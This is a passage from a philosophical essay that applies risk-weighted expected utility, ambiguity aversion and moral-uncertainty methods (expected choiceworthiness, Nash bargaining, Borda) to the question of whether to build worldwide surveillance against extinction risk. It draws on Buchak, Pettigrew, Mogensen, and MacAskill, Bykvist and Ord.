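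The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, sets out a theory called risk-weighted expected utility that permits Sheila's choice. Start with the value of the worst outcome. Then add each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with values *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, from worst to best, the score is

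*u*₁ + *r*(chance of at least *u*₂)·(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(chance of *u*₃)·(*u*₃ − *u*₂).

The function *r* rises from 0 to 1 as the probability goes from 0 to 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the score is the expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², unlikely improvements count for much less. An even chance of 100 species then scores 25, a quarter of 100, so Sheila takes the certain 49.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, recalls an older reason to want such a theory, a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It involves two choices, each about a lottery with 100 tickets. The first is between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays $1 million on 89 tickets, $5 million on ten and nothing on the last. The second is between $1 million on eleven tickets and $5 million on ten, with nothing on the rest. People tend to prefer the sure million in the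 first and the chance at $5 million in the second. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, however much she values the money, because the choices differ only in what 89 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option she picks. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² she can have both, provided she values $5 million between about 1.2 and 3 times as highly as $1 million.

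The theory can recommend a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another available series. Suppose Sheila plans two trips, each to a safe or a risky reserve, and exactly one of the two risky reserves will pay off. If she chooses one trip at a time, she picks the safe reserve both times and sees 98 species, although she would have been certain to see 100 by picking the risky reserve both times. Pettigrew replies that if she knows both choices are coming, she will compare the pairs and pick the risky reserves, and that if she doesn't know, she is no more at fault than someone whose evidence changes between two bets. A cautious government should therefore judge surveillance together with its other policies, because their risks may offset each other.

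Buchak points out that people with different attitudes to risk will mostly agree about a gamble they can repeat many times, since good and bad luck even out. These attitudes matter most in gambles that happen once and have very unequal outcomes, such as the one over humanity's survival.

### Two worlds, two verdicts

Suppose tyranny is as bad as the good future is good, so that *g* and *m* are both 1, with extinction at zero. In the running example, the score without surveillance is −1 + 0.99² + 0.89² = 0.772, where −1 is the value of tyranny, 0.99 is the chance of avoiding it, and 0.89 is the chance of the good future. The score with surveillance is still higher, at −1 + 0.98² + 0.93² = 0.825.

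The same changes could occur in a much more dangerous world, where surveillance cuts the chance of extinction from 90 per cent to 85.

| | Good future | Extinction | Tyranny | Expected value | Score with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing example, without surveillance | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.88 | 0.772 |
| Standing example, with surveillance | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.91 | 0.825 |
| Dangerous world, without surveillance | 9% | 90% | 1% | 0.08 | −0.012 |
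| Dangerous world, with surveillance | 13% | 85% | 2% | 0.11 | −0.023 |

Expected value rises by 0.03 in both worlds, but the risk-weighted score falls in the dangerous one. Squaring the probabilities gives little weight to an increase in the chance of an unlikely outcome. Raising the chance of the good future from 9 to 13 per cent adds only 0.009 to the score, whereas raising it from 89 to 93 per cent adds 0.073. The extra percentage point in the chance of tyranny lowers the score by 0.020 in both worlds.

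This result is strange for anyone who expects caution to matter most when people are desperate to survive. The scores below zero are even stranger, because they mean that a person with this attitude would prefer the certain end of humanity to either gamble.

Risk aversion changes little in the standing example. Someone who maximises expected value accepts surveillance unless tyranny is more than 4 times as bad as the good future is good. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², this limit falls to 3.7. Mogensen reports that Buchak considers it close to unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. That degree of risk aversion corresponds to raising probabilities to a power of about 2.6, and it lowers the limit only to 3.5. In the dangerous world, however, squaring probabilities cuts the limit from 4 to about 0.45.

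If tyranny is exactly as bad as the good future is good, surveillance is the worse choice under the squaring rule once the starting chance of extinction passes about 76 per cent. At Buchak's outer limit, the threshold is about 60 per cent. Few people think extinction is that likely within a century, so on the figures used so far, caution about the worst outcome is a weak reason to refuse surveillance.

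It becomes stronger if most surviving futures are disappointing. Suppose, as before, that a free civilization has only a one-in-ten chance of a near-best future, and that tyranny would be as bad as that future is good. Surveillance then raises the chance of a near-best future only from 8.9 to 9.3 per cent. It lowers expected value from 0.079 to 0.073, so even a risk-neutral person would reject it, and it lowers the risk-weighted score from −0.012 to −0.031.

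### If extinction is the worst outcome

All of this assumes that tyranny is worse than extinction. If the regime would be tolerable, extinction becomes the worst outcome, and risk-averse views give extra weight to preventing it.

Suppose life under the regime is worth half as much as the good future. In the standing example, surveillance raises the risk-weighted score from 0.801 to 0.884, and expected value favours it too. The effect of caution is clearer in a case where the two measures disagree. Suppose surveillance cuts the chance of extinction from 90 per cent to 85 but raises the chance of the tolerable regime from 1 per cent to 12, so that the chance of the good future drops from 9 per cent to 3. Expected value falls from 0.095 to 0.090, while the risk-weighted score rises from 0.009 to 0.012. A risk-averse person would therefore build the system even though a risk-neutral person would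 refuse it.

Risk aversion therefore has no fixed tendency to favour liberty over security.

### Pettigrew's argument

The negative scores in the dangerous world are a small version of a result that Pettigrew published as a challenge to longtermism. He considers a donor with a large sum who can do nothing, give to the fund in the earlier example, which he calls the Happy Future Fund, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. He measures value as total human pleasure minus pain, where one unit is a year of life at the highest level of happiness.

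His draft of January 2022 and the published article, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), give the four possible futures different numbers:

| Future | Value, 2022 draft | Chance, 2022 draft | Value, 2024 article | Chance, 2024 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | nearly all the rest | 10¹¹ | nearly all the rest |
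| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

In the draft, the Fund has the same three-to-one split between the happy and miserable futures as before, and each unit of probability is one in ten billion. The Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by six units and lowers that of each other future by two. The Fund has the highest expected value and the Foundation the lowest. Pettigrew then replaces expected value with Buchak's rule, using *r*(*x*) = *x*ⁿ, and reports that the order reverses for *n* above 3/2, with the Foundation best, doing nothing second and the Fund worst.

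The reversal has the same cause as the verdict in the dangerous world. When *n* is 3/2, a small rise in a one-in-a-million chance of the best future counts a thousandth as much as an equal rise in the chance of the worst one. The Fund's threefold advantage is far too small to make up for that. On the draft's numbers, even a much less cautious exponent of about 1.08 is enough to put the Fund below doing nothing. Sheila would have that exponent if she thought a certainty of 48 species better than an even chance of 100.

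The draft may have favored the argument too much. The 2024 article assumes that reducing extinction risk raises the probabilities of the other three outcomes in proportion to their size, so the happy future gains a hundred times as much probability as the miserable one. On that assumption, the Fund ranks below doing nothing only when the exponent exceeds about 1.4. That is still moderate caution, and anyone who would take 38 species for certain over the gamble shares it.

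The article also considers that art, science and other achievements might make the happy future better than its pleasure alone would, without making the miserable one worse. They would have to multiply the happy future's value by more than 2.5 to put the Fund back above the Foundation with an exponent of 1.5, and by about 8.5 with an exponent of 1.6. The Foundation's lead is more fragile if donors can also improve the quality of the futures that survive, because with an exponent of 1.5 the Fund then soon overtakes it again.

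Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He says in both versions that he expects the argument contains a mistake, but that he cannot find it. He accepts that the argument may be a reductio ad absurdum of the consequentialist reasoning behind longtermism. A longtermist could just as easily treat it as a reductio of Buchak's rule.

In the standing example, surveillance raises the chance of the good future by four points for every point it adds to the chance of tyranny, which is only slightly better than the Fund's three to one in the draft. The verdicts differ because the good future starts at 89 per cent in the surveillance case and at one in a million in the Fund's. A risk-averse person therefore has to decide what counts as the good future. If any decent and free world that lasts counts, the good future is probably likely, and risk aversion barely affects the verdict. If only a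 billion years of extraordinary happiness counts, it is very unlikely, and risk aversion weighs heavily against any measure that keeps humanity going at some risk of misery.

### Why the argument may not favour extinction

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) accept for the sake of argument that a good deal of risk aversion is warranted, but argue that it still wouldn't follow that anyone should hasten extinction. If avoiding a long, miserable future matters most, it is better to make misery less likely directly, for instance by working against permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, moving a given amount of probability from misery to a decent future is better than moving it to extinction.

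They also doubt that a Quiet End Foundation could exist. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, so anyone who seriously tried to end humanity would have to use means such as war, engineered disease or uncontrolled AI. A failed attempt could raise the chance of the outcome the risk-averse person most fears.

This is a good reply to the Foundation, but it does not support building the Panopticon. If the reply is right, the first priority is to work directly against totalitarianism, which is close to the opposite of building a tool that could entrench it.

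Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do find it awkward that the theory can favour humanity ending itself now over waiting to see whether it can help elsewhere. A common reason to keep humanity going is that later generations will know more and be able to do more, including helping elsewhere in the universe. Suppose that civilizations on two planets will share the same fate, with a 30 per cent chance of dystopia and a 70 per cent chance of utopia. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², this gamble is not worth taking on either planet. Humanity could end itself now, or first wait to see whether it gains the power to prevent the gamble on the other planet too, which it has an even chance of gaining. If each planet counts 100 for a utopia, −100 for a dystopia and 0 if empty, ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, although waiting seems better because it might spare the second planet. Waiting scores lower because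 it adds a middling outcome, which reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst.

People whose main aim is to avoid great risks may not have a reason to wait, unlike those whose main aim is to prevent great suffering. In the case of surveillance, this weakens the familiar advice to survive first and work out later which future to want, at least for anyone who follows Buchak's rule.

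### Choosing for people who cannot be asked

A government that builds or rejects the system takes risks with other people's lives as well as the lives of its own members. Buchak argues that when choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. She concludes that climate policy, which mainly affects future people, should be very cautious. Buchak (2026) has since connected taking risks for others with the question of how to distribute benefits and burdens among them.

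Pettigrew finds the default too strict, since it forbids taking a risk for someone even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it. He prefers to combine the attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious. In his example, a leader roped to seven other hikers must decide, without consulting them, whether to go on up a dangerous section. He thinks she should turn back, even though five of the eight would go on. The 2024 article instead uses a party during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the host can spend the budget on better food or on air filters. Since most people are fairly risk-averse, he concludes that even a bold donor may have to choose as a cautious one would.

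Mogensen objects that Pettigrew applies people's attitudes to risk at the wrong step. Pettigrew adds up everybody's well-being in each possible outcome and then applies a risk function to the totals. The alternative is to work out how each person would rate her own prospects and then add up those ratings. Mogensen builds a pair of gambles from Allais's lottery in which two people both prefer the same gamble for themselves, yet their total well-being is the same under both gambles whichever ticket is drawn. Someone who cares about justifying the choice to each person must pick the gamble they both prefer, but someone who cares only about totals has no reason to. So respecting people's attitudes to risk requires rating each person's own prospects, which a consequentialist cannot do.

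Rating each person's prospects fails for the distant future, though. A person who may never be born has no level of well-being in the outcomes where she doesn't exist, so we can't compute how she would rate the gamble. Mogensen tries grouping the possible outcomes by who would exist in them, but finds that this can rank a gamble lower merely because one more person in it has a life worth living. He thinks it is reasonable to limit the principle to people who are certain to exist, but that makes it largely irrelevant to the long-run future.

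According to Mogensen, Pettigrew answers that decision-makers owe people a justification only for the risk function they use, not for the act. Mogensen replies that this would hardly comfort two people who both wanted the other gamble. He seems to be right, because a rule that permits overriding what everyone affected wants for themselves is hard to present as respect for them.

On Mogensen's narrower principle, the people to consider are mostly those alive now. For the person with forty years left, again, surveillance would cut the risk of dying in an extinction from 4 per cent to 2 but raise the risk of seeing a tyranny begin from 0.4 per cent to 0.8. If she takes probabilities at face value, surveillance is better for her as long as a year of tyranny is less than four times as bad as an ordinary year is good. If she squares them, that limit falls only to 3.9, because she is very likely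 to avoid both extinction and tyranny either way.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether we should defer to people's attitudes to risk at all. If a person's attitude to risk is only her own way of pursuing her goals, it doesn't show what is good for her, and other people have little reason to adopt it unless they represent her in law or politics. They think the hikers' case depends on a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. That would also explain why it is fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if she might have been too cautious to buy one.

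They add a problem about choices that determine who will exist. Suppose you can have a child in your turbulent twenties, who will have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and will grow up timid, or wait until your stable thirties and have a different child, who will have a merely satisfactory life and will grow up bold. If you defer to the attitude to risk of the child you have, you will always find that you should have had the other one, because the timid child would favour the safe option and the bold child would favour the gamble.

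Surveillance might create the same circular problem. If people raised under constant observation grew cautious and people raised in freedom grew bold, each population could prefer the gamble the other faced. Nobody knows whether surveillance would change people in this way, but a principle that can make every choice wrong does not help anyone decide whether to build the system.

### Fear of being the cause

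The risk aversion discussed so far gives the worst outcome the same weight whatever caused it. A person with difference-making risk aversion instead compares the world with what it would have been without her act. In Rethink Priorities' opening example, she can choose a 99 per cent chance of saving ten people or a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves more people on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody.

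Suppose that in a hundred possible futures, surveillance saves humanity from extinction in five and turns one that would have gone well into a tyranny. With *g* and *m* at 1, it makes things better by 1 in five futures, worse by 2 in one, and no different in the other 94. The expected difference is 0.03, as before. But squaring the chance of avoiding the loss (0.99) and the chance of the gain (0.05) gives −2 + 2 × 0.99² + 0.05² = −0.037, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. Raising these chances to a power of only 1.24 is enough to make surveillance worse than doing nothing.

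The same function that favoured surveillance when applied to whole futures counts against it when applied to the difference a person makes. A person who cares about whole futures counts a 93 per cent chance of things going well, but one who cares about the difference she makes gets no credit for futures that would have gone well without her. She weighs only a small chance of rescue against a smaller chance of causing ruin.

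The report's results for charities follow the same pattern. Under Buchak's rule, without ambiguity aversion, projects that reduce existential risk did well if their effects lasted 10,000 years or more. Even a little difference-making risk aversion made the riskier projects worse than doing nothing. In one model, a donor who needed at least a 3 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up a certain rescue of ten would support none of the existential-risk projects that Rethink Priorities examined.

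This attitude is easy to recognise in someone asked to sign the order for the cameras, but hard to defend as concern for other people. It also depends on facts that nobody could ever check. Suppose the one tyranny occurs in a future that would otherwise have ended in extinction, and the other four rescued futures go well. The chances of the good future, extinction and tyranny are the same as before, but the score rises from −0.037 to −0.018 because the act did less harm to the world it changed, even though the regime's victims would be no better off.

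### When nobody knows the probabilities

The estimates of *b* are guesses, and a person may dislike relying on even the best available guess. Suppose *a* is 5 percentage points, *m* equals *g*, and the evidence shows only that *b* is between 0.2 and 4 points. The change in expected value, *a* − 2*b*, then ranges from a gain of 4.6 points to a loss of 3. Someone neutral about ambiguity might use the midpoint, a gain of 0.8, and accept the surveillance. Someone who considered only the worst estimate would refuse it. Someone who mixed the best and worst estimates would refuse it if the worst got more than about 60 per cent of the weight.

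That seems to count against building, but extinction risk is uncertain too. Suppose nobody knows whether the chance of extinction without surveillance is 2 per cent or 30, and the system would halve it. Without surveillance, the worst case is a 30 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of tyranny, with an expected value of 0.68. With surveillance and *b* at 4, it is 15 per cent and 5 per cent, with an expected value of 0.75. A person who picks the option with the better worst case would now build the system. If the true chance of extinction turned out to be 2 per cent, building it would have lowered expected value from 0.96 to 0.89.

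Ambiguity aversion can therefore count for or against the Panopticon, depending on whether someone applies it to the change the system makes or to the futures that result. It supports modest measures more clearly. Rethink Priorities found that existential-risk projects with a good chance of working and little chance of backfiring stayed worthwhile under ambiguity aversion, while riskier ones became worse than doing nothing when the aversion was stronger. Stockpiling masks and improving vaccines are more like the safer projects than a worldwide camera network is.

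### Precaution without a ranking

People often express caution as a Precautionary Principle. The strong form that Buchak discusses requires serious measures to prevent any serious harm we cannot rule out. She lists three common criticisms: the principle lacks a justification, it is vague, and it covers only one kind of worst case, although every policy carries some risk of harm.

Surveillance shows why the last criticism is strong. The principle requires surveillance because an easily made bomb might destroy civilization, but it also forbids surveillance because a tyrant might take control of it, and nobody can rule out either possibility.

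A stricter rule, to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, does no better. Both extinction and tyranny can happen with or without surveillance, so the two options have the same worst outcome and the rule can't decide between them. The natural repair is to minimise the chance of the worst outcome. In the standing example, that means building the system if extinction is worst, because its chance falls from 10 per cent to 5, and rejecting it if tyranny is worst, because its chance rises from 1 per cent to 2. The size of the other change makes no difference. If tyranny were worst, this rule would reject a system that eliminated the risk of extinction but raised the chance of tyranny by one in a million.

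Buchak's rule also needs a ranking, but it keeps every outcome in the calculation, so it can handle uncertainty about how bad a tyranny would be. In the earlier mix, nine in ten regimes would be tolerable and one in ten would be ten times as bad as the good future is good. Cruel tyranny is then the worst outcome, followed by extinction, with mild tyranny better than either. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², surveillance raises the score in the standing example from 0.780 to 0.842. In the dangerous world, where surveillance cuts extinction only from 90 per cent to 85, it lowers the score from −0.011 to −0.021, although expected value rises from 0.085 to 0.119.

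## Choosing when unsure which view is right

Someone can study all of these views and still not know which is right. More facts about pathogens or dictators wouldn't settle the question, because the doubt is about what matters morally. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty.

Some philosophers think moral uncertainty changes nothing, and that a person should act on the true moral view even if she cannot tell which one it is. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, call this a "singularly unhelpful answer" for anyone who has to decide. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue against it with the case of Charlie, who is fairly confident that only pleasant experience makes a life go well. He can plug into a machine that would make his life slightly more pleasant but entirely illusory, without real friends or achievements. Plugging in seems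 rash even if he is probably right about pleasure, and humanity would take much the same risk by accepting a comfortable tyranny.

The main methods for making such choices are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a person gives total utilitarianism an 80 per cent chance of being right and a suffering-focused view a 20 per cent chance. She expects a tyranny to be as miserable as the good future would be happy, so *m* equals *g* on total utilitarianism. On the suffering-focused view, misery counts a hundred times as much, so *m* is 100*g*. As in the standing example, surveillance would cut the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points and raise the chance of tyranny by 1.

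### Following the most credible view

The simplest method, My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever view seems most likely to be true. This person finds total utilitarianism most likely, so she builds the system.

But the answer depends on how she counts views. Total utilitarians disagree about whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. If she splits her 80 per cent confidence in total utilitarianism evenly among five versions of the theory, each gets 16 per cent, and the suffering-focused view becomes her favourite with 20. She would then reject the system, although she is no more confident in that view than before.

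The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, answer that two theories count as one if a person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that real people would then have very little confidence in any single theory. They imagine someone who is almost sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to badly-off people matter more, but unsure how much more. She gives 1 per cent to each of 98 versions of it and 2 per cent to utilitarianism. Under My Favourite Theory, she should follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism forbid the act that utilitarianism recommends.

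She could instead ask which option is most likely to be right. The result then doesn't depend on how the theories are divided up, and she again builds the system, by 80 to 20. But this method ignores how much is at stake, and it never recommends a compromise that every view considers second best. In another case from *Moral Uncertainty*, Susan has three options and no idea whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One option is fine if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Another is the reverse. The last is slightly wrong either way. The last option is the cautious choice, but both methods rule it out because no view ranks it first.

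### Adding up the stakes

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Greaves and Ord give the example of locking a bicycle. The chance of theft on any one day may be below 5 per cent, but locking the bike still makes sense because turning a key is far less trouble than losing it. The moral version is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option by how strong the reasons for it are on each view, multiplying each score by the chance that the view is right, and adding up the results.

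Some moral doubts are easy to handle this way. Suppose a total utilitarian is 80 per cent sure that well-being is pleasure, which would make a cheerful dictatorship worth 0.9*g*, and 20 per cent sure that it also requires freedom, which would make the dictatorship worth 0.1*g*. The dictatorship's expected value is then 0.74*g*. She would accept just under four percentage points of added tyranny risk for each percentage point of extinction risk averted, instead of the ten she would accept if she were sure that well-being is pleasure. The calculation works because a free future has the same value on both accounts.

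Total utilitarianism and the suffering-focused view agree on much less. Measured in hundredths of *g*, surveillance scores 5 − 2 = +3 under total utilitarianism. If the two views put the same value on happiness, it scores 5 − 101 = −96 under the suffering-focused view. The weighted sum is then 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 96 = −16.8, so she should refuse.

But perhaps the two views agree on how bad suffering is, and the suffering-focused view values happiness only a hundredth as much as the other view does. It then scores surveillance at 0.05 − 1.01 = −0.96. The weighted sum is +2.2, so she should build. The two readings differ only in how she matches the views' scales. The facts, her confidence in each view, and the suffering-focused view's ranking of the options and reasons for it are the same on both.

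MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe the same puzzle about prioritarianism, which could be utilitarianism with extra concern for the badly off or with reduced concern for the well off. Matching the two theories' scales at a point where they seem to agree cannot be a general rule. Both hold that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but a match based on this changes with the age of the people saved.

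A person's reasons for holding a suffering-focused view may help decide how to match it with total utilitarianism. Someone who came to it by thinking about agony, as in the comparison between the anaesthetic and the equally intense pleasure, probably believes that suffering matters more than total utilitarians suppose, which supports matching on happiness. Someone who came to it by doubting that there is any need to create happy people probably believes that happiness matters less than total utilitarians suppose, which supports matching on suffering. Many people hold the view for both reasons.

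If our person splits her credence between the readings, giving each 10 per cent, the one with the larger numbers dominates and the sum is −7.3, which counts against surveillance. The sum favours surveillance only if she gives the happiness-matched reading less than about 2.3 of her 20 points. Greaves and Ord recommend very low confidence in what they call "hysterical" theories, which multiply the importance of everything by a million. That advice is sensible but doesn't apply here, because matching on happiness is a natural way to understand the view.

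### Giving each view an equal say

If there is no fact about how the views' scales compare, a fair method might give equal influence to views held with equal credence. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as the same size on every view. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a view's scores are spread around their average. Equalising the gaps gives too much power to views that sort every act into "permitted" or "forbidden", because these views put nearly all acts at one extreme or the other.

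When the only options are building the system or doing nothing, the two proposals give the same result. Each view has one gap between the options, and equalising makes these gaps the same size. The +3 becomes +1 and the −96 becomes −1, so the sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, which amounts to a vote weighted by credence. Greaves and Ord observe that methods which equalise over only the two options being compared cannot reflect differences in stakes between views. Our person would build the system even if the suffering-focused view scored it at minus a million.

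### A narrower kind of monitoring

The choice so far has been between full surveillance and none, but Bostrom recommends starting with targeted measures. Suppose, again using invented figures, that monitoring only dangerous materials and laboratories cuts the chance of extinction by 2 points and raises the chance of tyranny by 0.01.

| Option | Total utilitarianism | Suffering-focused, same value of happiness | Suffering-focused, same badness of suffering |
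|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow monitoring | +1.98 | +0.99 | +0.01 |
| Full surveillance | +3 | −96 | −0.96 |

Total utilitarianism and the suffering-focused view both rank narrow monitoring above doing nothing, however their scales are compared. If the scales are matched so that the two views agree about happiness, moving from narrow monitoring to the full system gains about 1 on total utilitarianism and loses about 97 on the suffering-focused view. Maximising expected choiceworthiness then favours narrow monitoring, at +1.8. If the scales are matched so that the views agree about suffering, it favours the full system, at +2.2 against +1.6 for narrow monitoring.

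Equalising the variance over these three options also favours the full system at 80 per cent credence. Narrow monitoring would win if her credence in total utilitarianism fell below about 72 per cent. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the options also include scrapping existing laboratory safety rules, which would raise the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points. Both views reject this option, but it widens the spread of the total utilitarian scores so much that the method now favours narrow monitoring. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively accept this kind of dependence because nobody can survey every conceivable option. The obvious repair is to ignore any option that another option beats on every view. Here that removes both scrapping the rules and doing nothing. With two options left, the method again follows whichever view has more credence,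 so the full system wins.

The agreement on narrow monitoring is also less secure than the table suggests, because some of the futures that monitoring saved from extinction would later become tyrannies. If they did so at the same rate as other surviving futures in the standing example, about one in 90, they would add 0.022 points of tyranny to the 0.01 already counted. The total utilitarian score would hardly change, but the suffering-focused score would fall from +0.99 to about −1.3. For both views to still accept narrow monitoring, it would have to be combined with a measure that made tyranny slightly less likely.

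### Letting the views bargain

Another method, which Plant (2022) describes in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines a bargain between agents who represent the moral theories. Each agent controls a share of a person's resources equal to her credence in that theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss philanthropists who split their donations among causes in proportion to their confidence in the views that recommend them. But surveillance is hard to split. A system that covered 80 per cent of the world would leave about 1,600 of Bostrom's 8,000 undeterrable people unwatched.

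Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the method a precise form borrowed from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a fallback, the outcome if the negotiators fail to agree. It then scores each option by raising each view's gain over the fallback to the power of the credence in that view and multiplying the results. The option with the highest score is chosen, and lotteries between options are allowed. Changing the units of a view's scale multiplies every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and the views' scales don't have to be matched.

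If no deal means doing nothing, our person should choose narrow monitoring unless her credence in total utilitarianism exceeds about 99.5 per cent. The full system would leave the suffering-focused negotiator far worse off than no deal, and even a 1 per cent chance of it would cancel nearly all of that negotiator's gain over no deal. In a similar example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two views each assign full value to their own favourite option and none to the other's. A third option has 70 per cent of full value on both views, and bargaining selects it for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

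However, the result depends heavily on the fallback, and there is no fact about what would happen if two theories in one person's head failed to agree. If the fallback is each view's worst score among the three options, the solution is a lottery with about a 41 per cent chance of full surveillance and a 59 per cent chance of narrow monitoring. If the fallback is each view's worst score among only those options that no other option beats on every view, the chance of full surveillance rises to 80 per cent.

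Deciding by lottery whether to watch the whole of humanity seems wrong. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a related worry about a donor torn between helping poor people and helping animals. Many such donors want to split the money, but few would be just as happy to let a weighted coin decide where all of it goes. The Nash bargaining method treats splitting the money and tossing the coin as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Bargaining also needs a fallback in case the views can't agree. For surveillance, doing nothing is at least a natural one, since it is what would happen if no government acted.

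*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) traces its approach to an older proposal by Bostrom and others, who suggested treating the competing theories like delegates to a parliament. In our case, the outcome depends on the parliament's voting rule. A simple majority would pass the full system, because 80 per cent of the delegates are total utilitarians, while a rule requiring every party's consent would lead to narrow monitoring.

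A parliament also has many questions on its agenda, which allows compromises that a single vote does not. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is evenly divided between two views and faces two choices. On one view, the first choice matters much more, and on the other, the second does. If she bargains over each choice separately, she flips a coin for each. If she bargains over both together, she follows each view on the choice that matters more to it. This outcome is attractive, but it makes the advice depend on how many decisions she considers at once.

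### Rights and absolute priorities

A rights-based view may rank the options without measuring how much better one is than another, so it can't be included in the sum. For such views, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the Borda Rule. Under each view, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The rule weights these scores by credence in each view and adds them up. Suppose our person has 80 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, which ranks full surveillance first, narrow monitoring second and doing nothing last, and the remaining 20 per cent in a rights-based view that ranks them in the opposite order. Full surveillance then scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, narrow monitoring scores 0 and doing nothing scores −1.2. Full surveillance would score highest as long as her credence in total utilitarianism was above one half.

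This lets a rights-based view count without dominating, but it discards the view's main claim about surveillance, that some wrongs are far graver than others. A rights-based view with a threshold is easier to include, because it already weighs rights against the size of the danger.

Absolute prohibitions create the opposite problem. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should lie, but he has a tiny credence that lying is never permissible. If that view treats lying as infinitely bad, any credence in it outweighs every other consideration. Lexical suffering-focused views could dominate decisions about surveillance in the same way. They would also rule out narrow monitoring, since even 0.01 points of tyranny is more than none.

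One reply is to give such views no credence, but that would mean being certain that no argument could ever support them. Accepting the result doesn't work either. Anyone who gives a little credence to the view that surveillance is infinitely wrong should also give a little to the view that letting people die in a preventable attack is infinitely wrong. The sum then contains infinities on both sides and is undefined, so the method gives no recommendation. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, for instance if there is a small chance that churchgoing leads to an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution there either.

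They also suggest another way to match the scales. Doug could assume that the two views agree about how bad it is to lie, so that the absolutist view gives saving lives almost no weight. For surveillance, this means assuming that total utilitarianism and a lexical view agree about how bad tyranny is. Full surveillance would then score +3 on total utilitarianism and −1 on the lexical view. The system would be worth building if our person had more than a third as much credence in total utilitarianism as in the lexical view. So a lexical view does not have to dominate, but only because she matches the scales in the way that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find less natural.

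### When large populations decide

Greaves and Ord find a different kind of dominance. One of their cases is a choice that slightly benefits everyone now alive but carries a small risk of extinction. Refusing surveillance is such a choice, since it spares people the cameras but leaves the danger in place. Greaves and Ord compare the total view with rivals such as the average view, which ranks populations by average well-being, and presentism, on which only past and present people matter. As the possible future population grows, the stakes grow without limit on the total view but stay bounded on any rival that favours the risky choice. If that population is large enough, the total view determines the choice, however little credence it has.

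The earlier calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If the future holds ten million billion lives, the full system is worth about 300 trillion lives on total utilitarianism with *m* equal to *g*. A century of constant observation might harm the present generation as much as the loss of a billion lives. If a year of a living person's life has the same value on both views, a credence of about one in 300,000 in total utilitarianism is enough to justify the system, even when the rest of one's credence is in a view on which only people alive now matter.

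Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take this as evidence against maximising expected value across moral views. Cremer and Kemp object that these methods tend to favour total utilitarianism if we assume a very large future population. Their objection is fair when the choice is between total utilitarianism and a view focused on the present. It does not show that moral uncertainty favours surveillance, because the rivals Greaves and Ord consider do not include views that give extra weight to suffering. A larger future raises the stakes on those views as much as on total utilitarianism, so the size of the future population alone cannot decide between them.

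Strictly, the view that comes to dominate may be a critical-level view, on which adding a person improves the world only if her life is better than some fixed level. This can change how a mild tyranny ranks. Suppose a life is worth 100 in the good future and 50 under a tolerable regime, and the critical level is 60. Total utilitarianism ranks the regime halfway between extinction and the good future, with a break-even ratio of 0.5. The critical-level view ranks it below extinction, with a ratio of 1.25.

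### Keeping the choice open

Extinction cannot be undone, nor can a truly entrenched tyranny be undone by the people living under it. But a government that declines to build the surveillance system this year can still build it next year, which gives an uncertain person a reason to wait until she knows more.

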